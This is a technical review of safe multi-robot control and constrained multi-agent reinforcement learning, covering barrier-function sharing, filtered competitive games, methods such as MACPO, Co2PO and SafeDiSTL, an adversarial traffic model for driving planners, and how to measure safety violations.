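Take two robots that drive towards each other along a line at speeds $v_1$ and $v_2$, and let $h$ be the distance between them minus the minimum distance they have to keep. Their approach reduces $h$ at the rate $v_1+v_2$, so the barrier condition is

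$$v_1+v_2\le\gamma h.$$

The robots can divide this joint condition into two separate ones:

$$v_1\le\theta\gamma h,\qquad v_2\le(1-\theta)\gamma h,$$

where $\theta$ is robot 1's share. If both robots obey their own limits, adding the two inequalities gives the joint condition. The permitted pairs of speeds form a product set that shrinks as the robots approach, but neither limit depends on the speed the other robot is choosing.

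Suppose the robots are 5 metres apart, must keep a distance of 1 metre, and use $\gamma=0.5$ per second. Then $h=4$, and they may close the gap at up to 2 metres per second. With equal shares, each may drive towards the other at up to 1 metre per second. If robot 1 would otherwise drive at 1.5 metres per second and robot 2 at 0.3, the joint condition would allow both speeds, but the equal split slows robot 1 to 1 metre per second.

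For robots that control their acceleration, Wang and colleagues divide the safety condition according to braking ability. In one of their schemes, a robot that can brake at 3 metres per second squared takes three quarters of the condition when it meets a robot that can brake at 1. The stronger robot gets more freedom to accelerate when the pair has room to spare, but has to brake harder when the robots must separate.

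*Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares such splits in simulations with five types of robot, including one that can drive only forwards. With 30 robots and equal shares, a robot had no control input that satisfied all its conditions in 3.48% of control steps. Shares based on each robot's ability to manoeuvre reduced this to 1.92%. For the forward-only robots, which benefited most, the rate fell from 13.47% to 6.62%.

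No split can keep a pair safe if their combined braking ability is too low. A robot with several neighbours may also face demands that it can meet individually but not all at once. In that case, Kim and colleagues make it brake as hard as possible. *Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Safety Barrier Certificates* (2019) uses a similar fallback and warns that it can cause deadlock, where robots get stuck before reaching their goals.

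### When one robot does not comply

Kim and colleagues' guarantee holds only if every robot enforces its share. In the example on the line, suppose robot 2 ignores its limit and drives at a constant 2 metres per second, while robot 1 drives at its limit of $0.25h$. The robots reach the minimum distance after about 1.6 seconds. Robot 1's limit then becomes negative, so it starts to reverse, but too slowly to avoid robot 2. If the robots are points, they collide about 2.2 seconds after the start.

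Robot 1 could protect itself by satisfying the whole condition alone, assuming that robot 2 always drives at full speed. Its limit is then $0.5h-2$. At the starting distance it has to stop, and at any shorter distance it has to back away, even if robot 2 is standing still.

This caution works poorly in a crowd. Kim and colleagues tested a filter that treats every neighbour as a worst-case moving obstacle. With 20 and 30 robots, fewer than 5% reached their goals, compared with 94.7% and 89.6% under the team's own shared method. Robots using the cautious filter had few safety violations but often froze.

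When a robot meets human drivers, nobody has assigned each of them a share of the responsibility for avoiding collisions. *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions* (2024) defines responsibility as an agent's willingness to depart from its preferred control to avoid a collision, and proposes learning how agents divide it. This may help a robot predict what a driver will do, but the driver may still act differently.

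### Learned coordination above a fixed controller

A filter can keep robots apart without helping them reach their goals. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference with a two-level system. Every eight time steps, a learned policy gives each agent a nearby target position. A fixed controller then steers the agent towards the target and corrects any movement that would break a distance constraint.

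The controller writes each constraint as $h_i\le 0$, with the sign reversed from the barrier function above. It adds a slack variable $\mu_i\ge 0$ and requires

$$h_i+\mu_i=0.$$

The states and slacks that satisfy this equation form a surface, the constraint manifold. The controller keeps only the part of each movement that runs along the surface. It can compute this correction from a formula instead of solving a quadratic program at every step, which cut the estimated training time from about 137 to 9.4 hours.

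Guo and colleagues tested the system on six navigation tasks, four in two dimensions and two with simulated drones. They trained it with three agents. An agent counts as safe if it stays safe for the whole episode, and as successful if it also reaches its goal. All figures are percentages of agents:

| Task | Safe, controller alone | Successful, controller alone | Safe, with learned targets | Successful, with learned targets |
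|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover a set of goals | 97.6 | 49.2 | 99.8 | 87.3 |
| Reach assigned goals | 98.8 | 71.0 | 99.7 | 71.9 |
| Form a line | 96.9 | 48.2 | 99.7 | 85.8 |
| Reach goals with bicycle-like steering | 97.2 | 54.7 | 98.6 | 64.7 |
| Simplified drones | 99.6 | 42.9 | 99.8 | 93.7 |
| Realistic small drones | 98.6 | 94.9 | 99.9 | 99.2 |

With neither the safety controller nor learned targets, only 32% to 74% of agents stayed safe. The controller alone raised this above 96% in every task, but many agents got stuck or took poor routes. In the bicycle task, the controller reduced success from 59.2% to 54.7%. Learned targets helped greatly in three tasks but hardly at all when each agent had an assigned goal in the simplest setting. The trained system stayed close to 100% safe in tests with up to 21 agents or obstacles.

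Guo and colleagues prove that, under several assumptions, the agents stay safe in continuous time. They attribute the remaining violations to finite time steps, errors in observing neighbours, constraints that cover only the nearest neighbours, and situations with more active constraints than an agent can satisfy.

The proof also has a gap. Each agent must cancel the effect of its neighbours' motion on its constraints, and Guo and colleagues assume it can calculate this effect from the neighbours' positions and velocities. But the required distance grows with the closing speed, so its rate of change also depends on the accelerations the neighbours are choosing at the same moment. The distance formula also relies on both agents braking, so it may leave too little room if one doesn't.

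### Training opponents with their filters on

Filters can also restore the minimax theorem for opponents who must stay safe. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies a touchdown game in which two four-legged robots each try to reach the other's end of a small field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. In a collision, the robot that was moving faster towards the other is at fault.

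Wu and colleagues call an action safe if, whatever the opponent does, the robot ends up in a state from which it can stay safe. A perfect filter replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves safe actions unchanged. Each robot's permitted actions then depend on the state but not on the opponent's current choice, so the permitted joint actions form a product set in every state. The filtered game also has a value.

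They prove that an equilibrium of the filtered game gives policies that no safe opponent can exploit. The filter leaves safe policies unchanged, so an opponent who could gain by switching to another safe policy could make the same gain in the filtered game, which is impossible at an equilibrium.

The theorem does not cover opponents who take risks. At the crossing, such a filter would make each car wait whenever the other might go. Two cars with filters would never cross, and a driver without one could go every time. The touchdown game discourages this risk-taking because a robot that causes a collision loses.

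The training has two stages:

1. A robot learns to stay safe against an adversary that tries to make it fail. This produces a fallback policy and a function that estimates how safe each action is, which together form the filter.
2. Two robots learn to win with their filters switched on. Each uses an independent learning method, and some of its opponents are earlier versions of the policies.

Each robot keeps the same filter at deployment. Wu and colleagues compared this method with four others that learn safety and the task together, each tested without the filter and with it added only at deployment. In simulation, robots trained with the filter won 76.5% of their games and stayed safe in 90.0%. Against their strongest opponent, they lost more games than they won, by a margin of 11% of games. For the other eight methods, this margin was between 54% and 75%.

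Adding a filter only at deployment raised the safe rates of the other methods by up to 22.4 percentage points, but their win rates changed by no more than 7.4 points. Their policies still output actions that the filter had to correct. In a second game, with one attacker and one defender, adding the filter at deployment did more harm. For a method that ends training episodes after a violation, the win rate fell from 68.1% to 46.0%, and the safe rate did not improve.

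The 11% margin is only a lower bound on how exploitable the policies are, because the opponents came from a fixed pool, and an opponent trained specifically to beat these policies might do better. The pool did include robots without filters, so the result also gives some evidence about reckless opponents. The learned filter is imperfect, since one episode in ten was still unsafe, and Wu and colleagues leave guarantees for imperfect filters to future work.

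They also tested a real robot against a human opponent, with ten trials in each role. The robot trained with the filter scored in seven trials as attacker and held out until time ran out in seven as defender. It stayed safe in eight attacking trials and nine defending trials. The next-best method succeeded in five trials as attacker and six as defender, but the difference is too small to be strong evidence with so few trials. Another method stayed safe in all ten defending trials, but only because it wandered across the field without contesting the attacker, and it never stopped a touchdown.

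## Constrained deep multi-agent reinforcement learning in experiments

The algorithms with convergence proofs have run mostly on small games. A robot with many joints has far too many states for a table of action probabilities, so researchers represent its policies with neural networks. They usually train these networks centrally, with additional networks called critics that predict future reward and cost from the whole state. They use these predictions to update the policies. After training, each agent acts on its own observations, without the critics.

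### Updates in sequence and learned prices

*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) introduced MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, two methods that later studies still use as baselines. The agents share one reward, and each agent $i$ has its own limit on a cost $c_i(s,a_i)$, which the other agents affect only by changing the state.

In MACPO, the agents update one after another in random order. On its turn, an agent looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward, given the new policies of the agents that moved before it. The policy must keep the agent's predicted cost within its limit and stay inside a trust region, a set of policies close to the current one. The theory rests on the bound

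$$V^{c_i}(\pi')\le V^{c_i}(\pi)+L_i(\pi_i')+\nu_i\sum_{h=1}^{n} D(\pi_h,\pi_h'),\qquad \nu_i=\frac{4\gamma\max|A_i|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $L_i$ is the predicted change in agent $i$'s cost from its own new policy alone. $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, taken at the state where it is largest. The advantage $A_i$ is the extra cost of an action compared with the policy's average. The last term accounts for changes by the other agents. If the steps are small enough to keep the bound under every limit, the reward never falls and every joint policy is safe, provided the first one is.

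The bound fails if the cost depends on the joint action, as it does in the matrix game. That game has one step, so $\gamma=0$ and the bound's last term vanishes. From $(0.5,0.5)$, agent 1 predicts that moving to 1 will raise the cost from 0.25 to 0.5. The bound then limits the cost to 0.5 whatever agent 2 does, but the cost is 1 if both agents move to 1. *SafeDiSTL* describes a version of MACPO for shared costs, in which each agent's prediction accounts for the policies that earlier agents have just adopted. This would leave agent 2 no slack, as when agents take turns.

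Practical implementations also take much larger steps than the theory allows. *Co2PO* (Patel and Truong, 2026) runs MACPO with $\gamma=0.96$ and a target divergence of 0.016. Even if the largest cost advantage is 1, $\nu_i$ is 2,400, so a single agent's update adds about 38 to the bound. But if each step costs at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 25, so the bound no longer rules anything out.

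The implementation also averages the divergence over sampled states instead of taking the maximum, and it replaces the reward and cost with linear estimates. Because of these approximations, an update can break the limit. When no permitted step exists, the agent ignores its reward for one update and only lowers its cost.

MAPPO-Lagrangian replaces the constrained step with penalties on each agent's costs, weighted by learned multipliers. Each agent has one multiplier per cost, and the agents still update in sequence. Clipping removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, often 20%, in one update. This avoids second derivatives, which take a lot of computation for large networks. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the method doesn't guarantee hard safety constraints. It may also be affected by the duality gap when costs are coupled.

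Gu and colleagues tested both methods on simulated robots that have to avoid unsafe areas. Each agent controls a different part of a robot's body, such as a group of joints. Over five runs per task, both methods started with unsafe policies but soon brought the cost close to zero and kept it there. Three methods without constraints kept incurring high costs. One of these, HAPPO, earned at least as much reward as the safe methods on every task.

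One of the unconstrained methods, IPPO, trains its agents independently. IPPO ignores cost, so its violations don't show how independent agents would perform if they were trained to respect a limit.

### Warning partners before a violation

Patel and Truong argue that many violations in cooperative tasks come from poor coordination, and that penalties correct them only after they have occurred. In their method, Co2PO, agents warn one another through a shared memory called a blackboard. At each step:

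1. Each agent estimates, from its own observation, the probability that its cost will exceed a threshold within the next few steps.
2. If this probability is high enough, the agent writes a message. It contains a summary of the agent's state, a vector for its intention, a number between 0 and 1 for its willingness to yield, and the estimated probability.
3. Each agent reads up to three messages, choosing senders whose state summaries most resemble its own.
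4. All agents act simultaneously on their observations and the messages they have read.

The threshold for writing adjusts so that agents write about 5% of the time. One Lagrange multiplier weights the team's cost, and other terms in the objective train the risk estimate and discourage writing.

The blackboard lets agents correlate their actions, which could help with problems like the crossing. But the objective doesn't fix what the intention vector or the yielding number means, so agents trained in separate runs may misread each other's messages, like the Hanabi players whose hints had different meanings.

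Patel and Truong tested Co2PO on seven tasks from the SafePO benchmark suite, with three runs of three million steps per task and a cost budget of 25 per episode. Their main measure is feasible return, the highest average return at any checkpoint whose average cost is within the budget. These are the results on the four velocity tasks:

| Task | Feasible return, MAPPO-Lagrangian | Feasible return, Co2PO | Final cost, MAPPO-Lagrangian | Final cost, Co2PO | Test episodes over budget, Co2PO |
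|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x3 HalfCheetah | 1,904 | 2,054 | 1.1 | 15.2 | 30% |
| 6x1 HalfCheetah | 1,778 | 1,894 | 2.2 | 8.9 | 29% |
| 2x4 Ant | 1,315 | 1,418 | 1.4 | 13.8 | 45% |
| 4x2 Ant | 1,374 | 1,468 | 1.5 | 11.3 | 42% |

Co2PO's feasible return was about 7% higher on average than MAPPO-Lagrangian's, but it broke the limit far more often. MAPPO-Lagrangian had no test episodes over budget in any of these tasks. Co2PO's final costs are within the budget, so most of its violations must have come earlier in training. Its average cost peaked at between 126 and 154, at least five times the budget, while MAPPO-Lagrangian's never went above 4. (A summary table in the same paper gives Co2PO's mean peak as 231, which does not match these figures.) Patel and Truong accept that such violations may rule the method out for some real systems.

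The messages may not have produced the gain. MAPPO-Lagrangian used less than a tenth of its cost budget, which suggests that its Lagrange multiplier was too high. The multiplier started at 0.78 with a step size of 0.00001. If it changes once every 16,000 steps in proportion to the unused budget, it falls only to about 0.74 by the end of training. Co2PO started with a multiplier of 0.1, adjusted it with a step size 50 times as large, and used a policy learning rate more than five times as high.

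Patel and Truong's ablations, which remove one component at a time, support the claim that the messages help. Without the blackboard but with the same settings, the feasible return was 1,907 on 2x3 HalfCheetah and 1,365 on 4x2 Ant, almost the same as for MAPPO-Lagrangian. Agents that wrote to the blackboard at every step scored 1,915 and 1,284. When Patel and Truong stopped training the risk estimate, the return on 4x2 Ant fell to 566, so badly timed messages may be worse than no messages. However, the results come from only three runs per task, and the gain of 94 on 4x2 Ant is about as large as the standard deviation of MAPPO-Lagrangian's result.

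### How much the benchmarks test coupling

Whether the speed limit couples the agents depends on whether they control one robot or several. Patel and Truong describe agents that share a space, which sounds like separate robots. If each robot had its own speed limit, each could simply slow down, and the limits would hardly be coupled. But the task names match those in Gu and colleagues' benchmark, where "2x3 HalfCheetah" means that two agents control three joints each of one running robot. If the names have the same meaning here, the constraint is coupled, because there is only one speed to limit and it depends on all the joints.

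Even so, this limit is much easier to meet than a collision limit, because the agents don't have to agree on who goes first and a slow gait satisfies it for everyone. Co2PO stayed within budget at the end of training even without its blackboard. Recombining agents from different training runs would also be an odd test here, since nobody plans to control a robot's legs that way.

The three goal tasks look more promising because agents navigate a shared space and can get in one another's way. In the easiest version, though, every method had zero cost, so the constraint made no difference. HAPPO, which ignores cost, had the highest feasible return at 13, compared with 10 for Co2PO and 7.1 for MAPPO-Lagrangian.

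In the two harder versions, every method exceeded the budget in every test episode, with average final costs between 47 and 87. (Patel and Truong write that no method met the budget in any goal task, but their table contradicts this for the easiest one.) In the first of these versions, HAPPO had the lowest cost and Co2PO the highest. These tasks show that current methods can fail badly, but not that coupling is the reason. Costs can also come from fixed hazards that an agent could avoid alone, and the results include only the total cost. Running each agent through the course by itself would show how much of the cost depends on its partners.

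### A limit on the whole team

*SafeDiSTL* uses tasks whose limits are clearly shared by the team. Three agents push one package past obstacles that it must not touch. Four agents pass through narrow gaps while staying close enough together to communicate. Six traffic controllers let vehicles into a shared city centre, which must not become too full.

The method addresses the problem that a shared cost doesn't reveal which agent should change its behaviour. It charges the team for the worst violation in an episode, and only at the moments when that violation grows. If $v_t$ is the size of the violation at step $t$ and $m_{t-1}$ the largest so far, the charge is

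$$\Delta_t=\max\{0,\ v_t-m_{t-1}\},$$

and these charges add up to the worst violation. The method then differentiates the safety margin through the simulator to find how strongly each agent's action influenced it. With $n$ agents and influence shares $w_{i,t}$ that sum to 1, agent $i$ receives the cost $n\,\Delta_t\,w_{i,t}$. If the violation grows by 0.2 and three agents have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their costs are 0.36, 0.18 and 0.06, which average 0.2.

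The shares measure the size of an agent's influence but not its direction. An agent that pushes the package away from an obstacle can therefore receive as much blame as one that pushes it closer. Unequal shares also act like a different penalty weight for each agent, so in principle the team could settle at an equilibrium that is not its best safe policy.

With one obstacle, six training runs per method and 500 test episodes per run gave these results for the package task, in percent of episodes:

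| Method | Reached the goal | Avoided all contact | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, no constraint | 75.7 | 10.4 | 8.8 |
| MACPO | 0.0 | 9.1 | 0.0 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9 | 33.4 | 7.0 |
| SafeDiSTL | 42.2 | 82.0 | 35.6 |

The last column matters most. MAPPO-Lagrangian avoided contact three times as often as unconstrained MAPPO, but it reached the goal safely slightly less often, because in many of its safe episodes the package never arrived. MACPO, which had kept costs near zero when several agents jointly controlled one robot's body, was neither safe nor successful here. SafeDiSTL was clearly better with one obstacle, but with three it reached the goal safely in only 3.5% of episodes.

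The differences were smaller in the other tasks. When the four agents had to stay connected, SafeDiSTL met the limit in 54.7% of episodes and MAPPO-Lagrangian in 56.6%. In the traffic task, all three constrained methods nearly eliminated overcrowding. SafeDiSTL kept 71.4% of the unconstrained throughput, compared with 47.6% for MACPO and 42.5% for MAPPO-Lagrangian.

Part of SafeDiSTL's advantage may come from basing its cost on the worst violation, since the other methods trained on a cost for every step. All the constrained methods also used central critics, as in Patel and Truong's comparison, so these results don't measure how much independent learning would reduce safety.

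### A motion planner and hostile traffic

Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *World Models as Adversaries*, use a form of self-play to make a planner for self-driving cars more robust. The planner comes with a model that predicts how surrounding traffic will move, and Nie and colleagues turn this model into an opponent. Training has two stages:

1. They freeze the planner and train the traffic model to control up to two nearby vehicles in a way that lowers the planner's score. To work out how much each attacker contributed, they rerun the scene with that vehicle driving normally.
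2. They freeze the attackers and train the planner in both normal and hostile traffic. The training emphasises attacks where the planner does worst compared with its original version, and it penalises large changes to how the planner drives in normal traffic.

Only the planner has to respect the safety limits, which are 5% for collisions with other road users, 3% for collisions with fixed objects and 2% for leaving the road. These rates depend on both sides' behaviour, but while the attackers are frozen, the planner faces a fixed single-agent problem, like an agent whose partners' policies stay fixed during its turn to update.

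Unlike the usual multipliers, the weights on progress and on the three safety costs always add up to 1, and the method pushes a cost's weight up only if that cost exceeds its limit by more than the weighted average. Suppose collisions are 10 percentage points over their limit and leaving the road is 1 point over. The method may then lower the weight on leaving the road even though the planner is breaking that limit, whereas an ordinary multiplier would rise. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that their update does not guarantee that the planner meets every constraint.

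The trained planner scored 80.05 out of 100 on a set of hard driving scenes, up from 77.45 for the original. On 80 scenes built around encounters with pedestrians, its score rose from 34.89 to 40.70.

Freezing either the planner or the attackers while training the other also helped. When Nie and colleagues instead updated both in a single alternating loop, one of three runs failed, training took 2.35 times as much computation, and the score on the hard scenes was only 78.30.

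They also tested the planner in traffic controlled by a held-out adversary. Compared with normal simulated traffic, this lowered the new planner's overall score by 3.14 points and the original's by 4.15. The separate collision scores, where higher is better, give a less favourable picture:

| Planner | Collision score, normal traffic | Collision score, hostile traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.15 | 88.24 |
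| After training | 93.38 | 91.54 |

The new planner did better in both kinds of traffic, but hostile traffic reduced its collision score by twice as much. The held-out adversary was not very good at causing collisions. Two of the seven planners tested had slightly better collision scores against it, and it mainly slowed planners down and reduced their safety margins. These scores are not violation rates, so they don't show whether the planner met its limits of 5%, 3% and 2%.

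The held-out adversary was trained with the same method as the one the planner trained against. A harder test would train a new adversary against the finished planner, since the first adversary learned to exploit only the original planner. The proof that supports freezing the adversary applies only to planners that stay close to the original.

### How to measure violations

For agents that learn in the real world, violations during training count as much as those afterwards. A suitable measure adds up the excess in every episode,

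$$\sum_{k=1}^{T}\max\{0,\ C_k-\alpha\},$$

where $C_k$ is the cost of episode $k$. Cheap episodes then cannot offset expensive ones, as they do in the average when the agents in the matrix game alternate between safe and unsafe policies.

After training, averages can also hide bad episodes. If the mean cost is 12.3 under a budget of 25, every episode could be safe, or one in ten could have a cost of 123 and the rest a cost of zero. Reporting the share of episodes over the limit and the mean cost of the worst few percent would distinguish these cases. In Patel and Truong's tests, the cost is also averaged over agents, so with two agents, an average of 25 could mean that one incurs a cost of 50 and the other incurs none.

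Tests should also run the policies exactly as they will be used. Patel and Truong trained agents with random action choices but removed the randomness for evaluation. This can change the expected cost, as it does in the matrix game.

Measuring how often rare violations occur takes many test episodes. If agents complete $N$ independent episodes without a violation, the true rate could be as high as about $3/N$, at 95% confidence. Having no violations in 500 episodes is therefore consistent with a rate of about one in 167. Supporting a claim of fewer than one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 episodes without a violation.

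Unlike these measures, cross-play detects agents that are safe only with the partners they trained with. It takes little extra work because researchers usually train several runs anyway. Six runs of a two-agent team give 30 mixed teams, and researchers can report the constraint cost of each.
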